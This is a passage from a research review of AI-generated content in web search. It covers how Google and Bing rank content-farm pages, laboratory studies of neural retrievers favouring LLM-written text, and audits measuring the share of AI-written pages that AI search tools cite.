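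At least one of these sites appeared in the top ten for 43.8 percent of the queries, and in the top 20 for 63.5 percent. The true figures are probably higher, because fewer than a third of the 59,046 sites in the results had enough usable pages for the classifier. Bing ranked the machine-written sites only slightly lower, at a median position of 12 compared with 11 for the rest.

In these studies, AI pages rank clearly lower than others in Google and almost level with them in Bing. The search engines may differ, or the gap may come from the methods, because Graphite judged the article that ranked, while He and Govindan judged its site from a sample of 15 pages. A mostly machine-written site could rank well because of a few pages that a person wrote. Running both methods on the same queries would help show whether the search engines differ.

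All of these results date from 2025, and repeating the Bing study with the same detector would now give too low a figure. When He and Govindan built test sites with nine newer models, their classifier missed every site from five of them, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It still caught most sites from three others, such as GLM-5. Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 660 blog posts they tested from sites made with the website builder Wix in September 2026, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000.

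### Why AI text is rarer in results than on the web

By Graphite's count, about half of new English articles were AI-generated in early 2025, compared with 14 percent of the articles ranking in Google that June. This comparison exaggerates the difference because search results include old pages. If 40 percent of the ranking articles were published after ChatGPT's release and half of those were AI-generated, the AI share would be 20 percent even if Google treated AI-generated and human-written articles equally. Graphite doesn't report the ages of the ranking articles, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to older pages.

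Bulk publishing also makes AI text more common on the web than in search results. He and Govindan found 18 sites that share one advertising account and have more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site covers one narrow subject, such as eggs. A survey that samples pages at random can count any of these posts, but the first page of results for how to boil an egg has only about ten places, and one site is unlikely to get more than a few of them.

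AI pages also tend to have few links pointing to them. Visokay and colleagues found that AI text was most common on the domains with the fewest inbound links, and Google has used links to rank pages since it began. Many AI pages would therefore rank poorly even if Google ignored whether AI wrote them.

Finally, Google demotes some AI pages after they have ranked for a while. The SEO software company SE Ranking tracked purely AI-written content for 16 months, and OMR's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform at Google Search?* (2026) reports that the content rose quickly in Google's results and then suddenly fell. An agent that searched before the drop could have found and cited these pages. Laboratory tests suggest that some retrieval models favor AI text, which would work against all of these effects.

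### How AI content farms make money

He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive, such as something to sell or advertise, on 79.6 percent of the sites in Common Crawl made up mainly of AI text, compared with 59.9 percent of other sites. They found no such difference among the sites in Bing's results, so an agent could not use advertisements or affiliate links to tell which of its search results were AI-written.

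The AI sites are more likely than other sites to use advertising services that are easy to join, such as Google's AdSense (16.9 percent compared with 12.1 percent), and less likely to use services that accept only high-quality sites or that auction ad space (3.7 percent compared with 6.3 percent). A few don't depend on visitors, including a group of 32 near-identical sites that carry no advertisements but all link to sites that pay for links through a Russian network called SAPE to rank higher.

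In *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, Flynn and Fischer (2026) report that the ad-measurement company DoubleVerify counted 184 million ad requests from low-quality AI pages, or "AI slop", in January 2026 and 834 million in September. A page sends an ad request each time it has an advertising space to fill. The number of AI slop sites rose more than fivefold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while traffic to them quadrupled, so average visits per site fell by at least a fifth.

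These figures need some caution because DoubleVerify sells a tool for avoiding such pages, and the tool relies on the company's proprietary definitions. DoubleVerify's *Introducing DV’s AI SlopStopper for Social, Maximizing Media Quality and Campaign Performance* (2026) announced the tool for social media. Another company, Deepsee.io, found less growth. Its count of AI slop domains rose from 96,791 to 221,194 in a year, according to Digiday's *AI 'girlfriend ads' are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* (2026).

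Some of the growth also comes from sites that can make money without appearing in Google. Digiday describes networks of sites that attract visitors with ads for AI "girlfriends" and then show them pages full of other ads. DoubleVerify estimates that these networks drew over 2 million visits a month in early 2026. The rise in ad requests is therefore poor evidence that search results are getting worse.

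### Google's rules and spam updates

Google announced changes to its ranking and spam policies in *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024). Besides the rule against mass-produced pages, it introduced one against site reputation abuse, where outsiders publish on an established site to benefit from its ranking, and one against buying expired domains for the same purpose. Bing's results include reused domains. One that He and Govindan mention, CGS.org, belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted AI-written posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

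*SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) suggests that Google's rule on mass-produced pages targets their purpose instead of AI authorship because simple rewording defeats detectors that look at word choice. Madler's classifier for company blog posts, which looked only at how posts were organized and argued, scored 97.0 out of 100 at telling AI posts from human ones, and 96.1 after AI models had reworded their own posts. If this works on the wider web, Google could act against AI text itself, but it would then also demote accurate AI-written pages, such as a hairdresser's price list.

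Google expected the March 2024 update and its earlier work to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 40 percent, according to the announcement text reproduced in iThinkDifferent's *Google’s March 2024 update targets spam and promotes quality content* (2024). The small change that Robertson and colleagues found over the same period is compatible with that figure, because a domain can keep the same score while Google removes its worst pages. But it leaves little outside evidence for an improvement of that size.

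Google released four more spam updates between March and September 2026, and outsiders can see only some of their effects. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026) reports that Google would not say what percentage of searches the September update affected. The analytics company Diib studied 32,569 sites during that update's first three days and found that unpaid Google search supplied 31 percent of the median site's visits, down from 34 percent a week earlier. The share dropped by half or more at 10 percent of sites, compared with 5 percent in the earlier period. Search Engine Journal's *Google Completes September 2026 Spam Update After Nearly 14 Days* (2026) notes that the data doesn't show which sites Google identified as spam.

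GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), by the search consultant Glenn Gabe, gives more detail on four sites. One, whose pages were assembled automatically and included blocks of AI text, disappeared from the results of more than 200,000 queries. Another, which generated its pages from Amazon's product data and added AI text at the bottom, disappeared from the results of more than 14,000 queries. Google's systems clearly catch some sites of this kind, but Gabe chose sites that had lost rankings, so the cases don't show how many similar sites kept theirs.

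The exact losses are also uncertain because outside estimates of search performance can differ widely. Pagadala (2026), in *User First Intelligence*, found that two commercial platforms' estimates of monthly visits to one section of a telecom company's website differed by a factor of 7.5 to 27.1.

Some effects may still be temporary, as they were in 2022 and 2023. Reddit uses AI to translate its discussions, and the translated pages dropped sharply in Google after updates in May and June 2026. By October 1 they were surging again in several countries, according to Gabe, cited in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Phase Two Hit September 30th* (2026). Google accepts AI translations if they are good, so these pages may not be spam.

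These effects have also become harder to measure. Starting September 26, 2026, many rank-tracking tools recorded sudden changes that people using Google did not see. One tracking company said Google was giving incomplete and incorrect results to automated searches, according to Search Engine Journal. Anyone repeating the product-review study would have to deal with this, and research agents that get Google results through a scraping service might have to as well.

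Spammers who target AI answers can also succeed without a top ranking. *GEOHunter* (2026) notes that their articles only need to be among the pages that an AI search tool retrieves, and that spammers can publish on platforms the tool already treats as reliable. Daily Pakistan's *Google’s New Spam Update to Shake Up Search Rankings Worldwide* (2026) reports that Google extended its spam policies to AI Overviews and AI Mode in May 2026.

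### Narrow queries

An agent may search many times, often with long and specific queries, where a person might search once for "hot springs Tasmania". Such queries could return worse pages, because few good pages answer them and pages that are cheap to make can be profitable even when hardly anyone searches for their subject. Spammers have targeted these queries for years. Bevendorff and colleagues cite earlier research on "long-tail" spam, which aims to dominate the results for rare searches. Google expected its March 2024 update to affect sites made mainly to match very specific queries, according to iThinkDifferent.

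Nobody appears to have tested whether an agent's queries return worse pages. The closest evidence comes from Robertson and colleagues, who studied the warnings that Google places above some results. Longer queries were more likely to trigger a warning that Google had found no good match. This warning concerns relevance, and it had no consistent relationship with the quality of the domains. The researchers also trained a model to recognize low-quality data voids, and it found them for 0.44 to 1.16 percent of queries. Their queries came from social media, though, and an agent's could be quite different. A direct test would pair an agent's queries with popular ones on the same subjects and have people rate the top results without knowing which query produced them.

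Even if narrow queries are no worse, an agent that searches more often will come across more AI-written sites. If each of five how-to searches has a 43.8 percent chance of returning an AI-written site in the top ten, and the searches are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.562⁵, or 94 percent. Searches within a task are usually related, so the real chance is probably somewhat lower, and the agent would still have to open the page and decide to cite it.

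## Laboratory tests of whether retrieval systems prefer AI-written text

Researchers have run laboratory tests to see whether retrieval models, the software that scores how well a passage matches a query, favor AI-written text. The tests use pairs of passages with the same meaning, one written by a human and one by an AI, because AI-written pages in ordinary search results also differ from other pages in age, subject and links. Many retrieval models rank the AI-written version higher, a tendency known as source bias.

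### The paired design

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023), Dai, Zhou and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 to rewrite every passage in two collections of human-written text, SciFact (5,183 abstracts of scientific papers) and NQ320K (109,739 Wikipedia passages). They pooled the originals and rewrites, then ran queries for which they already knew the relevant passages. If a rewrite keeps the meaning of the original, the two are equally relevant, and an unbiased retriever should rank each above the other about half the time.

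To check that the rewrites were equivalent, the researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which. They judged the versions equally relevant in at least 98 percent of pairs and equal in quality in at least 86 percent. Annotators from outside the group would have been better because they would have been more independent.

Term-matching retrieval scores a passage by the query words it contains. The standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words, adds less for each further repetition of a word, and gives longer passages lower scores for the same matches.

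Neural retrieval uses a language model to turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers, and scores each passage by how well its list matches the query's. It can connect "thermal bath" with "hot spring" even though the phrases share no words.

The tests measure rankings with NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain). A relevant passage earns 1 / log₂(1 + position), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. NDCG is the total divided by the highest total possible. NDCG@1 counts only the first result, and NDCG@5 the first five. Dai and colleagues calculate NDCG twice for the same ranking, first counting only human-written passages as relevant and then only AI-written ones, and combine the two:

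Relative Δ = (NDCG human − NDCG AI) / (½ × (NDCG human + NDCG AI)) × 100%

A negative value means the retriever ranked AI text higher. For example, the neural retriever Contriever put a relevant human-written passage first for 24 percent of the 300 SciFact queries and a relevant AI-written one first for 31 percent. Its Relative Δ is (24.0 − 31.0) / (½ × 55.0), or −25.5 percent.

The Relative Δ of −25.5 is a modest preference for AI-written text, smaller than it sounds, because the scale runs from −200 to +200. Contriever ranked a relevant passage first for 165 queries, and that passage was the AI version for 93 of them, or 56 percent.

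### The original finding

All four neural retrievers that Dai and colleagues tested favored the Llama 2 rewrites in both collections, SciFact and NQ320K, with Relative Δ at NDCG@1 between −7.1 and −51.8. BM25 favored the human originals, at +23.9 on SciFact and +16.5 on NQ320K. The bias toward rewrites was even stronger in re-rankers, slower models that reorder the first batch of results. The re-ranker monoT5 reached −67.3 when it reordered BM25's top 100 results on SciFact.

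The gap narrows quickly as more results are counted. Contriever's gap shrinks from −25.5 for the first result to −5.5 over the first five, partly because both versions of a passage often appear among those five. An agent that opens five results from such a pool would often see the human version too.

BM25's preference for human text seems to depend on who writes the query. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rephrase the queries for eight collections. The preference weakened in all eight and slightly reversed in three. BM25 gives higher scores to passages whose vocabulary resembles the query's, and a language model's query is worded more like a language model's text. Research agents write their own queries, so BM25 probably favors human text less for them than the original result suggests.

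### The predictability explanation

Dai and colleagues noticed that the rewrites had lower perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If a model gives every word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Most neural retrievers start out as language models trained to predict missing words, so they might score predictable text higher whatever it is about.

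Wang, Dai and colleagues make the fullest case for this explanation in *Perplexity Trap* (2025). They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable rewrites, which the retriever ANCE scored as more relevant. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections. They also argue from a simplified mathematical model that learning to retrieve passages and learning to predict words change a network in similar directions.

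A correlation between averages is weak evidence about individual passages, so Wang and colleagues also estimated the causal effect of perplexity on relevance scores. They first calculated how much AI authorship lowers perplexity, and then how much the relevance score changes with that difference alone. Higher perplexity lowered the estimated relevance score in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection, and the effect was statistically significant in 10 of those 16. They describe the effect as relatively weak.

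The method works only if perplexity is the sole way AI authorship affects the score. If a rewrite also uses more specific words or drops a distracting aside, and that raises its score, the calculation attributes the whole gain to perplexity. The result could therefore be due to predictability or to almost anything else that changes when a language model rewrites a passage.

### The effect of training data

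The four retrievers in the original study had something else in common. All had been through supervised training on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of real search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, asked whether the bias was there before that step. They ran the same tests on four retrievers that had learned only from unlabeled text, and again after training on MS MARCO. (Their paper prints the formula for Relative Δ without the ½, but its numbers include it.)

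| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever (TQGen+) | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever (All) | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Before supervised training, the models share no common preference, and E5 strongly favors AI text on one collection and human text on the other. After supervised training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight results favor AI text. Five of the eight moved toward AI text, while the other three started with a large preference for it and lost most or all of that preference. Xion and Nejdl's claim that MS MARCO training consistently shifts rankings toward AI text is therefore too strong.

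The AugTriever results on SciFact also deserve little weight. After training, the TQGen+ version ranked a relevant passage first, whether human-written or AI-written, for fewer than 10 percent of queries, down from 46 percent, so its −75.9 comes from about 9 queries against 20. Contriever is the cleanest case because it still retrieved relevant passages well after training.

A larger study, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), supports the main point. It tested 13 neural retrievers on 14 collections. Its measure ignores relevance and subtracts the AI share of the top five results from the human share, giving more weight to higher places. Scores run from −1 (all AI) to 1 (all human).

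Huang, Chen and colleagues had proposed this kind of measure because NDCG can mislead when relevance labels are incomplete. In their hypothetical ranking of ten passages, human text takes six places, including the top two, but AI text scores higher on NDCG-style credit, 0.93 to 0.68, because nobody had judged the top two passages for relevance and they therefore received no credit.

Five of the 13 retrievers were trained mainly on relevance labels, and these favored AI text in all 70 pairings of retriever and collection, though not always significantly. The strongest bias, −0.340, means that AI passages held 67 percent of the weighted places. The five general-purpose embedding models, which are trained on broader mixtures of data, gave mixed results. GTE favored AI text in 13 of 14 collections, while BCE favored human text in 12. A search tool built on one of these models could therefore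 have either bias, or hardly any.

Huang, Bi and colleagues also trained three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO. Of the 42 results, 34 moved toward AI text, and 38 favored it after training. The exceptions are similar to those in the smaller study. For instance, Contriever went from −0.273 to −0.004 on the question collection HotpotQA. Both papers fit the idea that MS MARCO training moves retrievers toward a mild preference for AI text, whether they started with a preference for human text or an extreme preference for AI text.

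Other training data can have the opposite effect. When Xion and Nejdl trained the four retrievers on the human-written NQ320K passages, all four favored human text on that collection, with Contriever at +96.4. When trained on AI rewrites of the same collection, Contriever favored AI text, at −49.7. As AI text spreads across the web, developers who train retrievers on recent pages without checking who wrote them could strengthen the bias.

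### Why relevance labels would favor AI text

Huang, Bi and colleagues think retrievers learn a shortcut from the relevance labels. In MS MARCO, the passages marked as relevant are somewhat more predictable than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer, more specific words. AI rewrites differ from their human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to associate predictable, specific prose with relevance will therefore give AI rewrites higher scores.

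The retrievers' embeddings, the lists of numbers they use to represent passages, fit this account. Rewriting a passage with AI shifts its embedding in a fairly consistent direction, which partly matches the direction from irrelevant passages to relevant ones. AI rewrites are also often shorter, but lengthening them did not reverse the preference for AI text.

Predictability is therefore one surface feature among several, and apparently a minor one. Across 57.6 million query-passage pairs, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was between −0.021 and −0.033, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

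Xion and Nejdl tested the predictability explanation more directly. They attached a word-prediction component to each retriever to measure perplexity with the retriever's own network, then counted how often the more predictable version of a passage got the higher score. Chance would give 50 percent. On SciFact, the rate for Contriever was 42.2 percent before MS MARCO training and 46.1 percent after it.

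The first figure is weaker evidence against the predictability explanation than it looks, because Contriever favored human text at that stage and human text is usually less predictable. The second is stronger evidence against it, because Contriever favored AI text by then. But the word-prediction component came from BERT, an older language model, and may not work properly on a network that further training has changed. The test weakens the predictability explanation without ruling it out, and there is better evidence that training data is the main cause.

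### Ways to reduce the bias

If retrievers learn the shortcut from relevance labels, changing the training examples should weaken it. A retriever usually learns by comparing the relevant passage for a query with irrelevant ones, known as negatives. Some negatives normally come from the general collection and tend to be less polished than the relevant passages. Huang, Bi and colleagues instead used only negatives that were marked as relevant to other queries, so that polish no longer separated the two groups. The average bias fell from −0.097 to −0.023, which means that AI-written text's share of the weighted top five places fell from about 55 percent to 51 percent.

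This reduced accuracy somewhat, because negatives from the general collection are chosen to be hard to tell from the right answer, and a retriever learns from that. It also means that the experiment changed both polish and difficulty, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects.

Their second method needs no retraining. They average the shift between human passages and AI rewrites over 1,100 pairs, which gives a direction *n* of length 1, and remove that direction from the numbers *v* of every passage:

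v′ = v − (v · n) n

The pairs always came from collections other than the one being tested, to check that the method carries over to new material. Across five retrievers, between 10 and 67 percent of the average bias remained. The method also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 cases when a newer model, Qwen3-32B, had written the rewrites.

Dai and colleagues had earlier added a penalty during training whenever the AI version of a passage scored higher than the human one. Small penalties reduced the bias and large ones reversed it, with no loss of accuracy on human-written passages. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the effect of perplexity from a small sample and subtract it from each score, a correction that makes less sense if perplexity is not the main cause.

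None of these methods assesses whether a passage is true or its source suitable. They only change how a retriever responds to style.

### Models that choose or judge passages

A research agent's own language model also chooses among the results, but the evidence that it prefers AI-written text is much weaker. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 by giving each model a question and two passages with the same correct answer, then asking which passage it had used. Neither model showed much preference for its own rewrites over human text, and Llama 2 leaned toward the human passages.

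When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to rate the general quality of passages, both models rated AI text higher. When asked instead how suitable a passage was for answering the question, GPT-3.5 rated human and AI text about equally. Llama 2 still rated AI text higher, by about half a point out of five on questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ320K.

The order of the passages mattered more than who wrote them. Given one human passage and one of its own, GPT-3.5 picked whichever came first 64 to 68 percent of the time. A retriever that tends to rank AI text first can therefore lead a model with no preference of its own to choose that text more often. If the retriever puts the AI version first in 56 percent of cases and the model picks the first passage 64 percent of the time, the model chooses the AI version in 0.56 × 0.64 + 0.44 × 0.36, or about 52 percent, of cases.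 The effect is small, at least when both versions reach the model.

Models that judge relevance gave a similar result. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) had one Gemini model rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs and another grade the originals and the rewrites. The rewrites did not get higher grades, and slightly more of them got low grades. However, the judges rated rankings made by language models above a ranking built from human relevance labels, even though the latter scored much higher when measured against those labels. A developer who uses such a judge to choose a search system could therefore pick the wrong one, even though the judge does not favor AI-written text.

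Most of these results don't conflict with source bias in retrievers, because the models do different jobs. A neural retriever converts each passage into numbers before it has seen the query, and those numbers can easily reflect how polished the passage seems overall. A language model that reads the question and passage together can look for the answer in the passage.

That doesn't explain everything, because Dai and colleagues found the strongest bias in re-rankers, which read the query and passage together. Balog and colleagues also tested a re-ranker, RankT5, and found that rewriting barely changed most of its scores, with increases and decreases about equally common. RankT5 and monoT5 come from the same family of language models, so these results conflict. The studies used different rewriting models and different text (web passages in one, scientific abstracts in the other), and either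 difference could be responsible. Running both re-rankers on both sets of rewrites would be an easy way to find out.

### From rewrites to real content farms

Paired rewrites isolate style by keeping the content the same, but a content farm's page usually also differs from a good source in content. It may leave out the evidence, get facts wrong or stretch a little useful information over many paragraphs. A retriever with a mild preference for AI style could still rank such a page below a good human one because its content matches the query less well. It could also rank the page higher than these tests suggest, because spammers write with a query in mind and Dai and colleagues didn't give their rewriting model the queries.

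Chen and colleagues have a result that bears on this second possibility. They had models write passages directly from a question and its correct answer, instead of rewriting a human passage. GPT-3.5, which had been close to neutral with the rewritten passages, chose these new ones 86 percent of the time on one collection and 75 percent on the other. Llama 2 chose them 38 and 57 percent of the time. The samples were only about 100 passages each and both models are old, but a page may gain much more from being tailored to the question than from AI style.

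Accuracy helped a passage get used, but not reliably. When a true human-written passage competed with a false one the model had written itself, models used the true passage in 67 to 81 percent of cases. A true passage was always available, so the test doesn't cover data voids.

Commercial search engines also use links, site reputation and spam filters, none of which these experiments include. In the studies of real results, AI-written pages ranked below others in Google and almost level with them in Bing. If those engines have a source bias, other factors outweigh or cancel it. The laboratory results apply more directly to an agent that uses one of the tested retrievers to search a company's documents or a private index, which may have no spam filters.

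A better experiment would vary authorship and quality separately. Researchers could collect good pages and content-farm pages on the same questions, have a model rewrite both kinds, and put all four sets in one pool. They could then measure how many places in the ranking a page gains from AI style and how many it loses from poor content. Adding pages written for the exact query would also test how much spammers gain by targeting it.

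## Audits counting AI-written pages among the citations of AI search tools

Several groups have measured what share of the pages cited by AI search tools are AI-generated. Their estimates range from 7 to 88 percent, largely because they asked different kinds of questions and differed on whether to count partly AI-written pages.

### The audit of four tools

In the most detailed of these counts, Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions written by real people to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 257 on health and 175 on politics came from Search Arena, a collection of queries to AI search tools from spring 2025. The 280 on the environment came from users of a chatbot that answers from intergovernmental reports on climate and biodiversity. One health question was whether the medicines Zofran and bisacodyl can be taken together. The researchers dropped questions about countries other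 than the United States and entered the rest on the tools' public websites, with ChatGPT's web search switched on.

The answers cited 26,266 different web addresses. A script extracted text from 19,154 of them (73 percent). The others led to PDFs, videos or images, or to pages that had disappeared or would not load.

Pangram's commercial detector classified 15.2 percent of the readable pages as "Highly Likely AI", 0.7 percent as "Likely AI" and about 1.5 percent as "Possibly AI". Allaham and Diakopoulos counted the first two groups, a total of 3,056 pages, to get their headline figure of 16 percent. Including the "Possibly AI" pages would raise it only to 17.4 percent. The unreadable addresses could change the figure more, because if people wrote all the pages at those addresses, the AI-generated share of everything cited would be 11.6 percent.

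### The figures for each tool

Allaham and Diakopoulos report that AI-generated pages made up between 7.3 percent (ChatGPT) and 27.8 percent (Copilot) of all the addresses each tool cited. The totals include unreadable addresses, so these shares are not comparable with the overall 16 percent. Only ChatGPT's share can be reproduced exactly from the paper's counts. The totals for Perplexity and Gemini are swapped between two of the paper's tables, so each tool has two possible shares.

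| Tool | Flagged pages | All cited addresses | Reported share | Recalculated share | Rough share of readable pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 765 | 10,453 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 472 | 5,636 or 5,168 | 9.4% | 8.4% or 9.1% | 12% |
| Gemini | 782 | 5,168 or 5,637 | 14.7% | 15.1% or 13.9% | 20% |
| Copilot | 1,614 | 6,007 | 27.8% | 26.9% | 37% |

The last column is calculated as if 73 percent of each tool's addresses were readable. The paper doesn't report this rate by tool, and it would be lower for a tool that cites a lot of PDFs.

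Another oddity is that the flagged pages for the four tools add up to 3,633, which is 577 more than the overall count of 3,056. Some excess is normal, since two tools can cite the same page. But the totals for all cited addresses exceed the number of different addresses by only 998, so AI-generated pages would have to account for 58 percent of the overlap while making up only 12 percent of the addresses. Either the tools cite the same pages far more often when those pages are AI-generated, or there is a counting error.

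The ranking of the tools is probably sound anyway, at least at the top. Copilot had the highest share on all three topics, from about 22 percent of its sources on politics to 32 percent on health, so the mix of questions doesn't explain its lead. A more likely reason is that it cites more obscure sites. The 25 domains cited most often across the four tools are mostly well known, and each tool's own most-cited domains are similar. Copilot's top 25 supplied 16 percent of its citations, compared with 28 to 32 percent for the other tools. Visokay and colleagues found that AI text was most common on the domains with the fewest links from other well-linked domains.

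Health had the highest share of the three topics, at 16.3 percent, followed by the environment at 13.3 percent and politics at 11 percent. The paper's text puts the environment first, but that is true only of the number of pages. The order by share is slightly worrying because a bad source could do more harm to someone asking about drug interactions than to most people.

### Where the flagged pages came from

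The AI-generated pages were spread across many sites. Of the 6,258 domains with readable pages, 1,754 had at least one AI-generated page, and about two-thirds of those had exactly one.

The 25 most cited domains, led by Wikipedia, supplied 23.8 percent of all citations but few of the AI-generated ones. Allaham and Diakopoulos report that these domains supplied 2.9 percent of the AI-generated sources. That figure looks too low, because their list of domains has 132 flagged pages on four of the 25 (Reddit, PubMed Central, Wikipedia and the journal publisher Frontiers), which is already 4.3 percent.

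Blocklists are of limited use against these pages. The 35 domains with the most flagged pages account for only about a quarter of the total, and several, including Reddit and Wikipedia, are sites that few people would want to block. Pangram flagged every cited page on 22 of the 35, and blocking just those 22 would remove 457 pages, or 15 percent of the AI-generated sources.

Some of the 22 look a lot like content farms. For example, the tools cited 41 pages from biologyinsights.com and 99 from five subdomains of sustainability-directory.com. Each subdomain covers a different subject. Pangram flagged all 140 pages.

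Another of the 22 is factually.co, which publishes AI-written fact checks. The tools cited 28 of its pages, and Copilot cited it more often on politics than any other AI-generated source. According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Factually*, one independent developer owns the site and runs it on donations, without advertising. It is therefore not SEO spam in the usual sense, and its homepage describes it as an "AI-powered research tool" that makes mistakes.

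Those mistakes can be serious. A blog post, *The future of fact checking is lies i guess*, describes two factually.co articles that wrongly denied that a federal agent had shot a Chicago pastor in the head with a pepper ball during a protest, although the event was widely reported. Both articles gave point-by-point explanations with many citations. An AI search tool that relied on either would repeat the result of another AI system's failed search, and a reader who checked the source would find what looked like careful work. Allaham and Diakopoulos don't report which 28 pages the tools cited, so these two may not be among them.

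Pangram also flagged pages on government hosts, but these flags are hard to interpret. The largest group was 44 of 1,078 pages on PubMed Central, or 4 percent. The US government runs this archive, but the journal papers in it are written by outside researchers, many of whom may have used AI only to polish their English. Some of the flags could also be mistakes. In Graphite's tests on articles from before ChatGPT, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.8 percent. At that rate, it would flag about 20 of the 1,078 papers even if people had written them all.

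The share was higher on earth.gov, at 11 of 77 pages. Official authorship is a good reason to trust a page about government data, even if the agency drafted it with AI, provided that someone at the agency checked it. The audit can't show whether anyone did. Allaham and Diakopoulos searched 200 flagged pages from across the sample for statements about AI use and found none.

### How much AI text the detector missed

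Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram and GPTZero before choosing between them. Both detectors correctly classified 200 human texts and 200 AI texts that the researchers had generated with simple prompts.

The researchers then ran a more realistic test on 15 recent articles from each of seven sites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI slop. Pangram classified 72 of the 105 articles as AI-generated and missed the other 33, or 31 percent. GPTZero flagged 73, but the two detectors disagreed on 19 articles. The researchers chose Pangram because it had missed one more article, which makes it less likely to overstate the AI share.

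If Pangram also missed 31 percent of the AI-generated pages among the citations and never flagged a human one, the usual correction for detector error reduces to a single division:

true share = 16.0% / 0.686 = 23.3%

This assumes that AI wrote all 105 articles, which the researchers consider reasonable but could not confirm. A site known for AI slop may still publish some human writing or copy it from elsewhere. Suppose that people wrote all 15 articles from one of the seven sites, and that these were among the 33 that Pangram did not flag. Pangram would then have caught 72 of 90 AI articles, and the corrected share would be 20 percent.

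The correction also assumes that articles on slop news sites are about as hard to detect as the AI-generated pages that search tools cite. Other tests of Pangram found fewer misses. Results from Visokay and colleagues imply that a recent commercial version misses about 13 percent of the AI text in the RAID benchmark, which would put the share at 18 percent. In Graphite's tests on newly generated articles, Pangram missed 1.4 percent. With that miss rate and the 1.8 percent false-positive rate, the share would fall to about 15 percent.

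A range of 15 to 23 percent therefore seems reasonable for the readable pages. The lower end depends on clean, undisguised AI text, so the true figure is more likely above 16 percent than below it.

### Graphite's higher figures for ChatGPT

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) of Graphite report much higher shares for ChatGPT alone: 38.9 percent of the pages it cited in January 2026 were AI-generated, and 42.7 percent in June. They needed real citations as the starting point for simulations of AI systems that retrieve their own writing.

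Druck and Smith used 843 "best X" questions, which asked for a comparison of products, businesses or other named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. The other 159 questions, which they call editorial, covered topics such as how to improve one's personal branding.

| Type of question | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Best X" | 41.1% | 45.8% |
| Editorial | 20.6% | 27.5% |
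| All | 38.9% | 42.7% |

The overall share rose by 3.8 points, less than it rose for either type of question, because editorial questions, which have the lower share, accounted for more of the citations in June than in January. With January's mix, the overall share in June would have been close to 44 percent.

Allaham and Diakopoulos's figure for ChatGPT was 7.3 percent, or about 10 percent of readable pages, so the gap is roughly fourfold. Their 16 percent figure covers four tools, so it is a less direct comparison.

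The choice of questions explains much of the difference between the audits' results. Druck and Smith's figure falls from 38.9 to 20.6 percent when only editorial questions are counted. Marketers care most about "best X" questions, because a mention in the answer can bring in customers, and AI makes it easy to publish a list that puts their own product first. Search tools have more official and academic sources to draw on for questions about politics, health and climate. In the four-tool audit, government sites received a third of the citations that went to the 25 most cited domains.

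The treatment of mixed text explains less of the gap. Druck and Smith counted a page as AI-generated if GPTZero labeled it "AI" or "Mixed", while Allaham and Diakopoulos left out pages that Pangram labeled "Possibly AI". In Graphite's sample of articles from the wider web, GPTZero labeled 6.4 percent as "Mixed". If the share was the same among ChatGPT's citations, leaving those pages out would lower the 38.9 percent to about 32 percent. False alarms can't account for the gap either, since GPTZero flagged only 1.4 percent of Graphite's pre-ChatGPT articles, even with "Mixed" counted as AI. Judging by the slop sites, GPTZero also doesn't seem to detect much more AI text than Pangram.

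The two studies also differ in when ChatGPT searched. Allaham and Diakopoulos switched search on for every question, while Druck and Smith kept only questions for which ChatGPT searched by itself. Graphite's *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking* reports that forcing a search changes the answers. It also cites an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that only 7 percent of ChatGPT responses in the United States include citations. Graphite found that 58 percent of responses to comparison questions used search, so "best X" questions are probably overrepresented among the answers in which people see citations. Druck and Smith's sample poorly represents what people ask ChatGPT, but it may be closer to what ChatGPT cites in everyday use.

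### Graphite's earlier report

Graphite reported almost the opposite in 2025, saying that AI content "does not perform in search". It found that people wrote 82 percent of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited, and AI wrote the other 18 percent.

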